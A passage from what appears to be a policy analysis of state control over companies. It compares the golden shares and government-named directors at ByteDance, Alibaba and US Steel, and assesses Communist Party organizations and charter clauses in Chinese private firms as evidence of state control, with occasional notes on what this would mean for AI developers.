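For AI, the two readings differ less than they appear to. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Kuaishou all develop AI models. If ByteDance puts a chatbot into Douyin, its answers are content, and the editor-in-chief and the safety committee could reasonably claim authority over them. Chinese rules already make providers of public AI services responsible for what their models generate, and the CAC enforces those rules. A right to supervise content could become a right to delay a model's release without any change to the bylaws.

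The rights attached to a golden share in one subsidiary may not cover the people who train the group's AI models. That depends on which company in the group employs them and owns the computers, and published accounts of the ByteDance stake discuss only news and video. It is also uncertain at Alibaba, where the business that makes the UC browser created Quark, relaunched as an AI assistant in 2025, but the cloud division develops the Qwen models. The 1% stake in Guangzhou Lujiao might therefore matter for Quark, which millions of people use, but not for the model underneath it.

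None of the reported special management shares is in a company founded to build AI models. The nearest case from 2026 is the national AI fund's small voting stake in DeepSeek, with no reported veto or board seat.

I put limited weight on this absence. Chinese company records have no field that identifies a golden share, as Sayari explains, so researchers look for clues: a holding of around 1%, a state body further up the chain of ownership, or a new director with no previous connection to the company. The first two clues would be of little help with AI start-ups, which take money from many small investors, some of them state funds.

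### Ten vetoes over US Steel

Nippon Steel announced in December 2023 that it would buy US Steel. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, could not agree on conditions, and President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump reopened the case that April and approved the purchase on 13 June, provided that the companies signed a national security agreement. The US government required a perpetual golden share, apparently for the first time in a CFIUS case, according to Cooley and colleagues.

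The government received one Class G preferred share and can appoint a director. US Steel needs written consent for everything on the list below, which summarizes Article VI of the company's June 2025 charter. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, an opinion piece hostile to the deal, reproduces that text in full.

| US Steel needs consent to | Until |
|---|---|
| Change its charter, except as the security agreement provides | No end date |
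| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or re-register outside the United States | No end date |
| Reduce, waive or delay the promised investments | No end date |
| Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant, except for temporary idling or events beyond its control | 18 June 2027 |
| Close, idle or sell any other production site, with the same exceptions | 18 June 2035 |
| Disregard what the Treasury and Commerce departments recommend on trade cases | No end date |
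| Make a material acquisition of a US business that competes with it or its suppliers | No end date |
| Let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a Midwest index | No end date |
| Take direct financial help from the Japanese government, apart from commercial loans and support for research in Japan | No end date |
| Cut employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 |
| Materially change where it gets raw materials and steel for its US business, unless the change is meant to benefit the company | No end date |

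(The table has eleven rows because the charter treats the plants as one subject with two dates.)

Some of these vetoes work as orders because they cover stopping or delaying something, whereas a veto over starting something leaves the initiative with the company. The government can make US Steel invest by forbidding it to delay an investment, and can keep a plant open by forbidding the company to idle it. The clause on trade cases goes furthest, because the company needs permission not to follow a recommendation from two government departments, which turns the recommendation into an instruction.

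Other entries matter less than they seem to. The price floor applies to spot sales, which made up 24% of sales in US Steel's flat-rolled business and 44% in its mini mills in 2024 (S&P Global, 2025). An S&P analyst thought the company's existing contracts already made such low prices unlikely. The golden share also does not cover Nippon Steel's operations outside US Steel.

Nippon Steel has played down the loss of control. Its head said that the company kept enough managerial freedom and that the golden share had been its own idea, according to Fortune (2025). The Daily Upside reported that the company wanted the powers to end after three or four years, but US officials refused.

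The golden share surprised lawyers who know CFIUS cases more than the vetoes did. The law firm Cravath notes that the committee's ordinary security agreements often give the government a say over plant closures and who sits on the board. David Plotinsky, who used to run the Justice Department's foreign-investment reviews, told S&P that the arrangement was in many ways not very different from what CFIUS often does. If he is right, the US government already has comparable rights in other companies without holding any shares in them, and a treaty that counted only golden shares as state control would miss those agreements.

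*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, defends the golden share as more flexible than an ordinary agreement. An agreement typically sets fixed limits, while the owner of a golden share can hear the company's case and decide not to object. The note also concludes that the arrangement is hard to challenge in court, because the law bars judges from reviewing the president's finding of a security threat.

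The drawback of that flexibility is that Article VI lists the subjects on which US Steel needs consent but sets no grounds for refusing it and no deadline for a reply. Belgium's golden shares were upheld in Europe largely because they specified both.

### Who holds the US Steel share

Under the June charter, US Steel needs written consent from Donald Trump or someone he designates while he is president. At any other time, it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, but the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* pointed out that the charter names Trump specifically.

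Techdirt and The Deep Dive both concluded that the US Steel golden share was a personal power of Trump's, not a government golden share. Trump's description has varied. *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?* (Bauerle Danzman, 2025) quotes him as saying in June, "We have a golden share, which I control." In November he wrote that he held the share.

The wording that names Trump personally makes little difference to whether the golden share counts as state control. He has the power only while he is president, and he obtained it by using a president's authority over foreign takeovers. When he leaves office, it passes to two government departments. The wording matters more for the company, because one person can change his mind faster than a committee. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*, Alvin Velazquez,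 a law professor at Indiana University, said US Steel's strategy could swing from one administration to the next, as regulation does.

On 20 November 2025, Trump designated William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, to use the consent powers (*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025). He also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. Both keep these roles while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

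The government published the letter in the Federal Register, so anyone can find out which official is responsible for the veto. The letter cites a later version of the charter than the one US Steel filed in June, and the terms may have changed between the two versions.

US Steel got one protection against misuse of the veto. S&P found that the company's charter bars people connected with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace US Steel's management, from acting as Trump's designee. The company was evidently worried that a private rival might influence the president and use the veto against it.

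### The threat over Granite City

US Steel stopped making steel at its Granite City plant in Illinois in 2023, but the plant kept processing slabs from elsewhere. In early September 2025, less than three months after the takeover, the company announced that the processing would end too. It said the roughly 800 workers would keep their jobs and pay.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then called US Steel's chief executive to say that Trump would use the golden share, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune (Paoli, 2025). On 19 September US Steel reversed its decision and said it would supply slabs to Granite City "indefinitely".

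Accounts differ on whether the Trump administration used its veto when it blocked US Steel's plan to stop processing at a plant. The Harvard Law Review note states that the administration exercised its right. The White House said only that it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025) quotes this statement under a headline about exercising the share. I prefer the White House's wording because the charter's procedure requires the company to ask for written consent, and the White House did not claim that US Steel had asked or that Trump had refused.

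Nobody tested whether the veto applied. The charter covers closing, idling or selling the plant but exempts temporary idling, and US Steel could have argued that a plant with all its workers on full pay was not closed. The company insisted it was complying with the security agreement. It declined to discuss whether the White House had blocked the move, saying only that it had found a way to keep using slabs at Granite City.

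The United Steelworkers (2025), which represents workers there, credited the company's change of plans to its own campaign, in which it disputed the company's reasons, lobbied politicians and planned a rally. The golden share may also have played a role, since the union was pressuring politicians and the administration could use the share to pressure the company. Without a golden share, Lutnick might still have called, and US Steel might still have given way to a government that sets steel tariffs. But the company changed its plans within days of an explicit threat, and no comparable evidence has come out about the stakes in ByteDance or Alibaba.

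The threat worked before the government had appointed its director to US Steel's board. The board had seven members in July 2025, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025), and Shapiro was appointed two months after the reversal.

The golden share came up again in US Steel's 2026 contract negotiations with the union. *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article reprinted by Portside, describes the security agreement as a complication for both US Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs. The charter's limits on plant closures and pay cuts strengthened the union's position before the talks began, because the company could not credibly threaten either without the president's consent.

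The United Steelworkers and US Steel reached a tentative contract agreement in November 2026. It covers more than 10,000 workers and includes $4.5 billion of investment at plants where the union represents the staff, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). If members approve it, the union will be able to enforce the investment commitment itself, whoever is president.

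### The three stakes compared

| | Beijing ByteDance Technology | Guangzhou Lujiao (Alibaba) | US Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1% | 1% | One preferred share with no economic value |
| Holder | A company that three state bodies own | A company that the regulator's fund owns | Trump while he is president, then two departments |
| Board seat | One of three directors | One new director, apparently an official | One director |
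| Known vetoes | Choice of editor-in-chief | None documented | Ten subjects |
| Duration | No known end date | No known end date | Perpetual, but some vetoes end in 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
| What outsiders can see | The stake and director; journalists saw the charter and bylaws | The stake and director | The charter, but not the security agreement |
| Known use | None | None | A threat in September 2025 |

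Beijing may be using its golden shares even though the last two rows record only Washington doing so. One would expect an empty record in China whether the state used these rights every week or never, because the CAC gains nothing by announcing that its director turned down an editor, and ByteDance would be unwise to complain. The White House, by contrast, issued a statement about Granite City because it wanted the credit.

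The American share is easier to examine, although part of it is hidden too. The exception to the clause on changing the charter refers to Article XII of the security agreement, which the government and the companies have not published. They summarized the agreement's main terms in a press release, as Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) noted in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, but outsiders cannot check the summary against the text. In the order that approved the takeover, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump also reserved the authority, which does not depend on the share, to issue further orders to either company on national security grounds.

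American politicians have not always distinguished Chinese golden shares from American ones when drafting rules. Months before the US Steel deal, Senator Lindsey Graham promised a bill to keep companies with a "Chinese golden share" off American stock exchanges. As Techdirt notes, he also wanted to delist any company with "a golden share structure", wording that would cover US Steel if it were still listed.

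The vetoes cover different subjects because the CAC wanted to control what people in China see online, while the Trump administration wanted to keep steel mills open. A government that took a golden share in an AI developer would presumably write the terms around its own priorities, which might include keeping data centres running and new computing capacity on schedule. Under terms like those at US Steel, the developer would need that government's consent to shut down a data centre, even if a treaty required the shutdown.

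## Directors named by a government

The golden shares in ByteDance, Alibaba and US Steel each came with a director. A director hears of a plan while the board is still debating it, whereas a government with only a veto may not hear of it until the company asks for consent.

### What one director can do

Directors can read the board's papers, question the managers and usually inspect the company's records. At an AI developer, a director could ask how a model did on its safety tests or when the next large training run starts. An ordinary shareholder would often have to go to court to get those answers, and might lose.

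Whether the director may share company information with the government depends on the country. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, a shareholder that has named a director can generally get the confidential information that the director gets, according to the law firm Morris James. Where the director also owes duties to that shareholder, the courts reason that one person cannot keep what they know in one role separate from the other. China's Company Law forbids directors to disclose company secrets without authorization. This rule probably makes little difference when the shareholder belongs to a regulator, which has other ways to demand information.

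A lone director has the least influence when the board votes. The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* requires more than half of the directors to attend a board meeting and more than half of all directors to vote for a resolution. Two directors on a board of three can therefore pass a resolution even if the third is absent, unless the company's own rules require unanimity or the third director's consent.

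### A duty to the company

Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, so they must act for its benefit and not for their own or anyone else's. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that shareholders with a right to name a director may wrongly expect that person to represent them and vote in their interests. Delaware courts have long held that such a director owes the duty to the corporation and all its stockholders. Laster and Zeberkiwicz (2014) add that each director must exercise independent judgment, and that ties to a large investor may expose a director to claims of disloyalty.

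A director's duty to the company is hard to reconcile with taking instructions from a state. Suppose a government wants an AI company to keep a loss-making data centre open until after an election. A director who votes to keep it open because a minister telephoned has breached that duty, but one who votes the same way believing that demand will recover has not. An outsider reading the minutes could not tell which reason was behind the vote.

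Chinese law imposes similar duties of loyalty and care on directors. At ByteDance's Beijing company, ByteDance owns the 99% that the state does not, so it is the shareholder best placed to enforce those duties against the state's director. To do so, it would have to challenge a director whom its own regulator helped appoint.

A government can also change what is in a company's interest. If a regulator can revoke a firm's licence, a director who urges the board to obey the regulator is giving sound commercial advice and not breaching any fiduciary duty. The same is true of a director who urges an American steelmaker that depends on tariffs to do what the government wants. Fiduciary duty may protect a company from a government that has no other leverage over it, but few AI firms are in that position in their home country.

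### Wu Shugang at ByteDance

Wu Shugang joined the board of Beijing ByteDance Technology in 2021 as the state's director. He had started his public career at the education ministry in 2007 and spent most of it in propaganda, according to the South China Morning Post, which used government websites and official media. He spent several years at the CAC, the internet regulator, as head of the division that supervises online commentary. In that job he visited companies to lead study sessions on the Party and Xi Jinping, according to the Financial Times article in the NZ Herald.

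The company's charter let Wu vote on matters including profit distribution and the appointment of the top three executives. The board had to meet at least once a quarter and whenever he proposed a meeting, so he could make the other directors discuss a subject but could not make them agree with him.

Wu's ordinary vote probably gave him less than the one-third share of power implied by the Shapley value. That figure is based on the assumption that the three directors take sides in random order, but Wu's two colleagues worked for the same group. If each of them backed management's proposals 95% of the time, independently of the other, they would split on 9.5% of proposals, and Wu's vote would decide only those. They would split even less often if they talked to each other before the meeting.

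The Financial Times described the clause on the editor-in-chief as a right to appoint ByteDance's chief censor, but the wording it quoted only requires the approval of the director, Wu, so management still picks the candidates. Dismissal needed his approval too, so ByteDance could not remove an editor he wanted to keep, which gave the editor good reason to listen to him between board meetings. At Weibo's main Chinese company, the state investor also has a veto over certain matters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Securing Shares and Appointing Directors"... China Directly Intervenes in Internet Companies' Management*.

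The state's board seat is in the Beijing company because ByteDance negotiated for the government to invest there instead of in the holding company, according to a person cited in BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021). In March 2025 the holding company's own board included its chair, ByteDance chief executive Liang Rubo, and Arthur Dantchik of the American trading firm Susquehanna (Osawa and Huang, 2025). ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had no seat on that board but controlled the company through shares with extra votes, so a count of directors would have missed his control.

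Outsiders had trouble following this. ByteDance removed a chart of its corporate structure from its website in early 2021, and its list of directors was also gone by that August. According to Fortune (2023), the chart it later published was apparently the first public overview in several years and, unlike the old one, explicitly mentioned Chinese state-owned enterprises.

### Zhou Mo at Alibaba

The evidence about Zhou Mo, the director at Alibaba's subsidiary Guangzhou Lujiao, is much weaker. More than three years after the appointment, Sayari (2026) reported only that a CAC official has the same name. Neither Alibaba nor the CAC answered the Financial Times' questions.

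The director Zhou Mo and the official of the same name are probably the same person. The name alone is weak evidence, because Zhou is one of the most common surnames in China. But Zhou Mo became a director as part of a deal with the CAC's own fund, which had good reason to choose one of its own people. A filing that gave the director's employer, or an official biography that mentioned the board seat, would show whether they are the same person.

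American lawmakers claimed more in a letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025). They wrote that Party-linked entities had gained board seats at key Alibaba subsidiaries and vetoes over sensitive content and data operations. They dated this to 2022, before the Guangzhou purchase, so the letter is weak evidence of a veto at Guangzhou Lujiao, though it might describe other subsidiaries.

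### The government's director at US Steel

Trump's letter of November 2025 identifies David Shapiro as chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, an office that helps large investors deal with the government. Shapiro also helped make the takeover happen. In a speech, US Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt, thanked him among those who had spent "countless hours" finding a way to complete it.

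PublicSource and the Harvard Law Review note both call Shapiro, the government's appointee, an "independent" director. In corporate law, the word usually means independent of the company and its managers. It cannot mean independent of the government here, because by default Shapiro keeps the seat only while he is a federal employee.

The government's vetoes belong to Trump's other appointee, William Kimmitt, rather than to the director, Shapiro. Before the director was appointed, Troy (2025), in *Nippon rounds out U.S. Steel board with 'world-class' American businessmen*, described the future appointee as someone Trump could order to block decisions such as factory closures. If US Steel wanted to close a plant, the board could outvote Shapiro, but Kimmitt could still block the closure by refusing consent.

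Shapiro's legal position is odd because, on the usual Delaware view, the directors of a subsidiary like US Steel must run it for the benefit of its parent. An American official therefore has a duty to look after Nippon Steel's investment. The *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* note likens the golden share to a principal-agent relationship, in which the company must act loyally towards the government. That may be a fair description of the vetoes, but it is close to the opposite of a director's duty. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars employees from taking part in official matters that affect the finances of an organization they serve as directors, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies.

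A lawyer at Morrison Foerster (2025) called a direct federal right to appoint a director "extremely rare", though foreign-investment reviewers have occasionally used similar arrangements. He noted that the government can also approve two other directors. If the board has otherwise stayed at its July 2025 size, the government can appoint or approve three of its eight directors.

### A career in government

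In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general, to its board and its safety and security committee (OpenAI, 2024). He had stepped down earlier that year as head of both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. He had held far more senior government posts than Wu, but no government is known to have the right to fill his seat.

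If the two seats fell vacant, OpenAI could replace Nakasone with someone who has no government background, such as a banker, but ByteDance would have to accept whomever the state's investment company chose next. The US government also has no known power to remove Nakasone if he votes in a way it dislikes.

A rule that treated every former official on a board as a government director would wrongly count many directors. Nippon Steel, for example, put a retired admiral, Timothy Keating, on US Steel's board four months before the US government filled its own seat there. The rule could also miss a government nominee who had spent a whole career in business. Critics still have reason to worry about appointing former officials, who may bring contacts and habits of mind that serve a government well.

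### TikTok's American board

Reports that the US government would have a seat on the board of TikTok's US joint venture were wrong, or at least premature. In September 2025 a White House official said that ByteDance would choose one of the seven directors and Americans would hold the other six seats, according to The Vibes' *China's ByteDance will get 1 of 7 board seats* (2025). Built In relayed reports that the US government would select one of those six directors, but said the government would have neither a stake nor a seat.

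The joint venture announced its board on 22 January 2026, and none of its members is a serving US official. NTD's *TikTok US Deal Finalized* names TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, along with people from Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake, the asset manager TPG and Susquehanna. Raul Fernandez, who runs the technology company DXC, is an independent director. The seventh director is David Scott of MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. His is the closest to a state seat on the board, and the state involved is neither the United States nor China. The parties have not published the full agreement, which could contain appointment rights that the list of names does not show.

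The board matters because the joint venture has authority over content moderation and trust and safety policy in the United States, according to its announcement on Silver Lake's website. Wu's seat had the most influence over roughly the same subjects in China. The US government took this authority away from ByteDance by changing the owners, without taking a board seat itself.

### When a company must name Party officials

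The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, a US law mainly about audits, also requires some companies to disclose information about their directors. The disclosure rule that the SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted under the Act applies only to companies whose auditors cannot be fully inspected by US inspectors because a foreign authority prevents it. Such a company must name every Chinese Communist Party official on its own board or that of its operating company. It must also report whether its articles of incorporation contain any text from the Party's charter.

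In reports filed in 2023, Chinese companies listed on American exchanges typically wrote that, to their knowledge, no director of the company or its operating companies was a Communist Party official. Many state-owned companies, whose boards often include such officials, had left those exchanges in 2022.

If this rule had applied to ByteDance while Wu was a director, the company would have had to name him, assuming he counted as a Party official, as the Financial Times described him. The rule's question about state shareholdings would not have revealed the 1% stake, because it covers only shares in the listed company owned by governments in the place where that company is incorporated. A holding company incorporated in the Cayman Islands would report only the shares owned by the Cayman government.

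The rule is weak because it applies only to companies whose auditors American inspectors cannot fully inspect. Goodwin's *SEC and PCAOB Prepare to Implement the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2021) pointed out that many companies would need only to write "not applicable". Inspectors gained full access to auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong in 2022, and a company whose auditor they can inspect need not name any Party officials on its board, even if they hold half the seats.

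### Seats set against shares

Commercial investors tend to get seats roughly in proportion to their money. The TikTok joint venture fits this pattern, going by the ownership figures in Fortune (2025), and the government seats do not:

| Company | Holder | Share of equity | Seats on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok US joint venture | ByteDance | 19.9% | 1 of 7 |
| TikTok US joint venture | MGX | 15% | 1 of 7 |
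| Beijing ByteDance Technology | Three state bodies, through one company | 1% | 1 of 3 |
| US Steel | US government | No economic interest | 1 of about 8 |
| Intel | US government | About 8% | None |

The ByteDance deal gave the Chinese government a third of the board seats for 1% of the shares. An investor interested in the return would not normally expect those terms, and a company would not normally agree to them. This is good evidence that the deal was about influence, which the 1% figure alone would not suggest. At Intel, where the US government had promised to stay passive, its share of the board is smaller than its share of the equity.

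When a company issues new shares, a government that buys none of them sees its percentage fall, but it normally keeps its right to name a director. The company can dilute that director's vote by adding seats to the board, if its charter allows. If ByteDance enlarged the Beijing board from three seats to nine, the state's director would have a ninth of the votes instead of a third, but would still receive all the board papers.

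## Communist Party committees inside private firms

The Communist Party can have an organization inside a Chinese company without owning shares or reaching an agreement with investors. Article 18 of the Company Law, as revised in 2023, requires companies to have one in line with the Party's constitution and to provide "necessary conditions" for its activities. This requirement supports Jiang Xisheng's explanation of why Huawei has a party committee, but not his claim that the committee stays out of business decisions.

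Article 18 gives the party organization no vote, no board seat and no right to see the board's papers. Article 17 requires a company to ask its trade union's opinion before it restructures, dissolves, files for bankruptcy or decides other major business questions, but neither article requires the company to consult the party organization.

The law covers only companies established in China. A Cayman Islands holding company at the top of a technology group therefore does not need a party organization, but the Chinese operating company that employs the engineers needs one if enough of them are Party members.

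### Branches, committees and secretaries

The Party's constitution requires an organization in any enterprise with three or more full Party members. These organizations are all informally called "cells", but the Party distinguishes them by size. Ma (2024), in *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*, gives the usual limits: a branch has 3 to 50 members, a general branch 50 to 100 and a committee more than 100. Ma attributes these numbers to Article 30 of the Party's constitution, but that article contains only the minimum of three. A higher Party organization can also approve a committee in a firm with fewer members, so the word "committee" suggests a large membership but is little evidence of authority.

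Party members at firms too small for their own branch can form a joint one. In 2020, six members from five internet companies did so in Dezhou, Shandong province.

Party members in the firm normally elect the secretary, who leads their organization, and a higher Party organization must approve the result. The higher organization can also appoint a secretary itself when it thinks this necessary. In large state-owned firms, the Party also chooses the senior managers. It has no formal power to do this in private firms, where the company often has a good deal of influence over who stands for secretary.

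The Party constitution also gives party organizations different roles in state-owned and private firms. In a state-owned firm, the party committee is to "discuss and decide on major issues". In a private firm, the party organization carries out Party policy, guides and supervises the firm's compliance with the law, looks after employees' interests and promotes the firm's healthy development. It has no power to make decisions for the company. According to Ma, the Party's central office suggested in 2012 that private firms invite the party secretary to important meetings. That suggestion would have been unnecessary if secretaries already had a right to attend.

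Enforcement is uneven. Ma reports that the authorities have seldom punished a firm for having no party organization when, for example, it lacked a suitable secretary or its employees had not transferred their party membership to their new workplace.

### Where the 73% figure comes from

At the end of 2017, 73.1% of China's private firms had a party organization, according to the Party's Organization Department. Articles about Chinese business often cite this figure, rounded to 73%, though it is almost nine years old. The state news agency published it on 30 June 2018, and Chinascope's *CCP Membership Approaches 90 Million* summarizes that report. The department's figure for a year earlier was 68%, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese Communist Party needs to curtail its presence in private businesses*.

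The 73.1% figure cannot be a share of all private firms. China had 14.369 million private firms in 2017, according to Xinhua's *China's private firms rising to prominence in past 70 years* (2019), and 73.1% of that is about 10.5 million. The Party had only 4.6 million grassroots organizations of every kind at the time, including those in villages and government offices. The department must have left out most small firms, or counted every firm that shared a joint branch, or both.

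Other counts of party organizations in firms differ widely. MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector* cites an official survey of 3,973 private firms that found party organizations in 48.3% of them in 2018, up from 35.6% in 2012. Among the firms without one, 84% said they employed too few Party members. Of the 500 largest private firms, 92.4% had party organizations in 2019. For foreign-funded firms, the Organization Department reported a share of 70% nationwide in 2016, while officials in Hangzhou later found only 12% in their city.

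Ma looked for party organizations in China's top 100 internet companies of 2020, using company websites and news reports. Of the 89 private companies, 76 (85%) had one. Three quarters of these had set up their first in 2013 or later, after Xi Jinping became Party leader.

### How much a party organization proves

Suppose the state controls 20 of 100 Chinese firms. If all 20 have a party organization, and so do 73% of the other 80, then about 78 firms have one. Finding a party organization in one of the 100 firms therefore raises the probability that the state controls it only from 20% to about 26% (20 of 78).

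The result depends on how common party organizations are among firms that the state does not control:

| Private firms counted | Share with a party organization | 20% rises to |
|---|---|---|
| Official survey, 2018 | 48% | 34% |
| Organization Department, 2017 | 73% | 26% |
| Leading internet firms, 2020 | 85% | 23% |
| 500 largest, 2019 | 92% | 21% |

The assumption that every state-controlled firm has one slightly overstates coverage. According to official figures, 92.8% of state-owned firms had one at the end of 2017, as SHINE's *Party membership at 89.56m by 2017-end* also reported. Using that figure lowers the 26% to 24%.

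The last two rows of the table are the relevant ones for a large AI developer, and they show that having a party organization is almost no evidence of state control. A treaty that counted it as evidence would classify nearly every big Chinese technology company as state-controlled.

Confirming that a firm has no party organization would be more useful than confirming that it has one. If 92.8% of state-controlled firms and 73% of the others have a party organization, learning that a firm has none lowers the probability of state control from 20% to about 6%. But outsiders can rarely confirm that a firm has none. Only 18 of Ma's 100 companies mentioned party work on their own websites, and Ma had to find most of the others through news reports.

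An inspector therefore needs to know what the party organization does, and in particular whether it has a way of affecting the company's decisions.

### Secretaries with a second job

The most obvious way, and a common one, is for the party secretary to also be an executive. Ma reports that all 722 firms on officials' list of important internet firms in 2021 had party organizations, and that a senior manager was the secretary in 76.7% of them.

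Researchers who visited four private companies in Guangdong province in September 2023, and published their findings in 2026, saw how much these arrangements vary:

| Company | Party members | Party secretary's other job |
|---|---|---|
| CVTE, electronics | About 1,700 of 6,000 employees | Chief strategic resources officer |
| NetEase, internet services | 1,331 of 30,000 | One of twelve vice presidents |
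| Haoyuan, a family tourism business | 66 of 550 | Director of arts and decorations, and a vice president |
| Lion TCR, biotechnology | Not reported | Not a top manager |

CVTE has the most elaborate organization, with a seven-member committee and 17 branches. The committee members' Party duties match their company jobs, so the member responsible for Party discipline also heads risk control. At CVTE and NetEase, the committees include senior managers but no directors, and neither company's chief executive is a member. Lion's chief executive called its party committee symbolic. At Haoyuan, the party organization mainly arranges study sessions and events, and the founder's family makes the commercial decisions.

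Four firms in one relatively liberal province cannot represent the country. The researchers also relied on accounts from secretaries and executives, who had reason to play down the Party's role to foreign academics. The differences between the firms are more convincing than the denials because they appear in job titles and committee lists as well as in what people said.

An executive who is also party secretary gives the Party a presence in management meetings but depends on the company for salary and career, so influence can run in either direction. Ma notes that before Xi took power, senior managers who led party organizations often put commercial interests first, and firms could easily bypass a secretary who was not a senior manager. Ma thinks this has changed since 2012. The 76.7% figure is consistent with either the Party having entered management or management having taken over the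 party organization.

### Consultation clauses in company charters

In 2015 the Party began telling state-owned firms to write its role into their charters, and officials later circulated ten model clauses. Some only express loyalty, while others require the board to consult the party committee before making important decisions.

*Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) examined how companies responded. Lin and Milhaupt searched the filings of all 3,446 non-financial companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2018, then read the charters of those that had made changes. The policy was mandatory for state-owned companies, but about 10% of them had adopted none of the clauses. Of the 2,438 private companies, 143 (5.9%) had adopted at least one, although Lin and Milhaupt found no official request from those years for private firms to do so.

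The private companies mostly chose the milder clauses:

| Clause | State-owned adopters | Private adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Follow the Party's constitution | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Pay for party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| Set up a Party discipline committee | 75.8% | 22.1% |
| Board consults the party committee first | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Party may nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
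| Top executives also serve on the party committee | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| Managers consult the party committee first | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The chair is also party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| Full-time deputy party secretary | 27.4% | 3.4% |

These percentages cover only companies that adopted at least one of the clauses. Among private adopters, 36.6% require the board to consult the party committee. That is 53 companies, or about 2% of all the listed private companies in the study, compared with about 66% of all the state-owned companies.

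That makes the clause far better evidence than the existence of a party organization. For a listed company in 2018 with a 20% prior probability of being state-owned, finding the board-consultation clause would have raised the probability to about 88%. (The calculation is for state ownership, because Lin and Milhaupt sorted companies by who owned them. A private company that gave the Party a real say would count against the clause here, even though an inspector would want to catch it.)

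Lin and Milhaupt also examined which private companies chose to adopt the clauses. In 64% of adopters, the chief executive or at least one director had once held a government or Party post of a certain rank, compared with 47% of non-adopters. After controlling for size, industry and other differences, such a connection raised a company's chance of adoption by just under 3 percentage points, a sizeable effect given that fewer than 6% of private companies adopted any clauses. Each additional percentage point of direct state shareholding raised that chance by about 0.3 percentage points and was also associated with more intrusive clauses. Political connections had little effect on which clauses a company chose.

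They conclude that private companies used the clauses mainly to signal loyalty without giving the Party a regular role in running the business. But they think dismissing the policy as empty rhetoric would be a serious mistake. In January 2017, shareholders of the state-owned company Tianjin Real Estate Development failed to approve its new clauses by the required two-thirds majority. Regulators then temporarily stopped such votes at companies where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. This suggests that the wording mattered to officials, although the evidence is about state-owned companies, not private ones.

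Party clauses in company charters have since become more common. China's securities regulator revised its governance code in 2018 to require party organizations in listed companies, according to the proxy adviser Glass Lewis. In late 2019 the central leadership called on private firms to set up party committees. By 2022 nearly half of listed private companies had a party clause. About 82% of these companies used standard wording that repeats the Company Law and adds no powers. The other 18%, or roughly 9% of all listed private companies, had clauses that went beyond the standard wording.

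A charter can also understate the Party's presence. CVTE has one of the most extensive party organizations that researchers have described in a private firm, but its charter contains only the standard wording, added in April 2022, about four years after its party committee became active. A consultation clause shows only that the board must ask for the Party's advice, and Lin and Milhaupt's data do not show how often boards asked for it or whether they followed it.

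American disclosure rules also leave much of this undisclosed. NetEase, which is listed in New York, stated in its annual report for 2022 that no member of its board was a Communist Party official and that its articles contained no text from the Party's charter. Both statements can be true while a vice president serves as party secretary, because he is not a director. In a letter to the US securities regulator, Lin and Milhaupt argued that investors should be told when someone holds posts in both a company and its party committee.

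### Influence over staff and content

Party organizations can recommend members for senior managerial and technical jobs, according to Ma, although the board and managers still make the appointments. At 37 Interactive Entertainment, an online games company, 46% of senior managers were Party members. This is weak evidence of influence over hiring, since ambitious people in China have their own reasons to join the Party and the managers may have joined before the company hired them. Ma also cites a Wenzhou news portal where members held 59.3% of the core jobs, but the newspaper Wenzhou Daily owns that portal.

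Weibo offers better evidence. Ma reports that it set up a party committee in 2015 under pressure from Party bodies in Beijing and put Party members in jobs moderating content. At Yuewen, an online reading platform, the Party gained influence through recruitment. The chief editor, a co-founder, was not a Party member when the company began in 2015, and one of the new party organization's priorities was to recruit him.

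The clearest recorded effect of a party committee on a private company's product is at NetEase. During the Party congresses of 2017 and 2022, a team guided by the committee checked the company's news and advertising against the Party's guidelines and suggested more than 200 changes. A NetEase representative told researchers that the party organization had no influence on commercial decisions. Both accounts can be true if the company treats news as a political matter, as regulators did when they used their golden shares in ByteDance and Alibaba.

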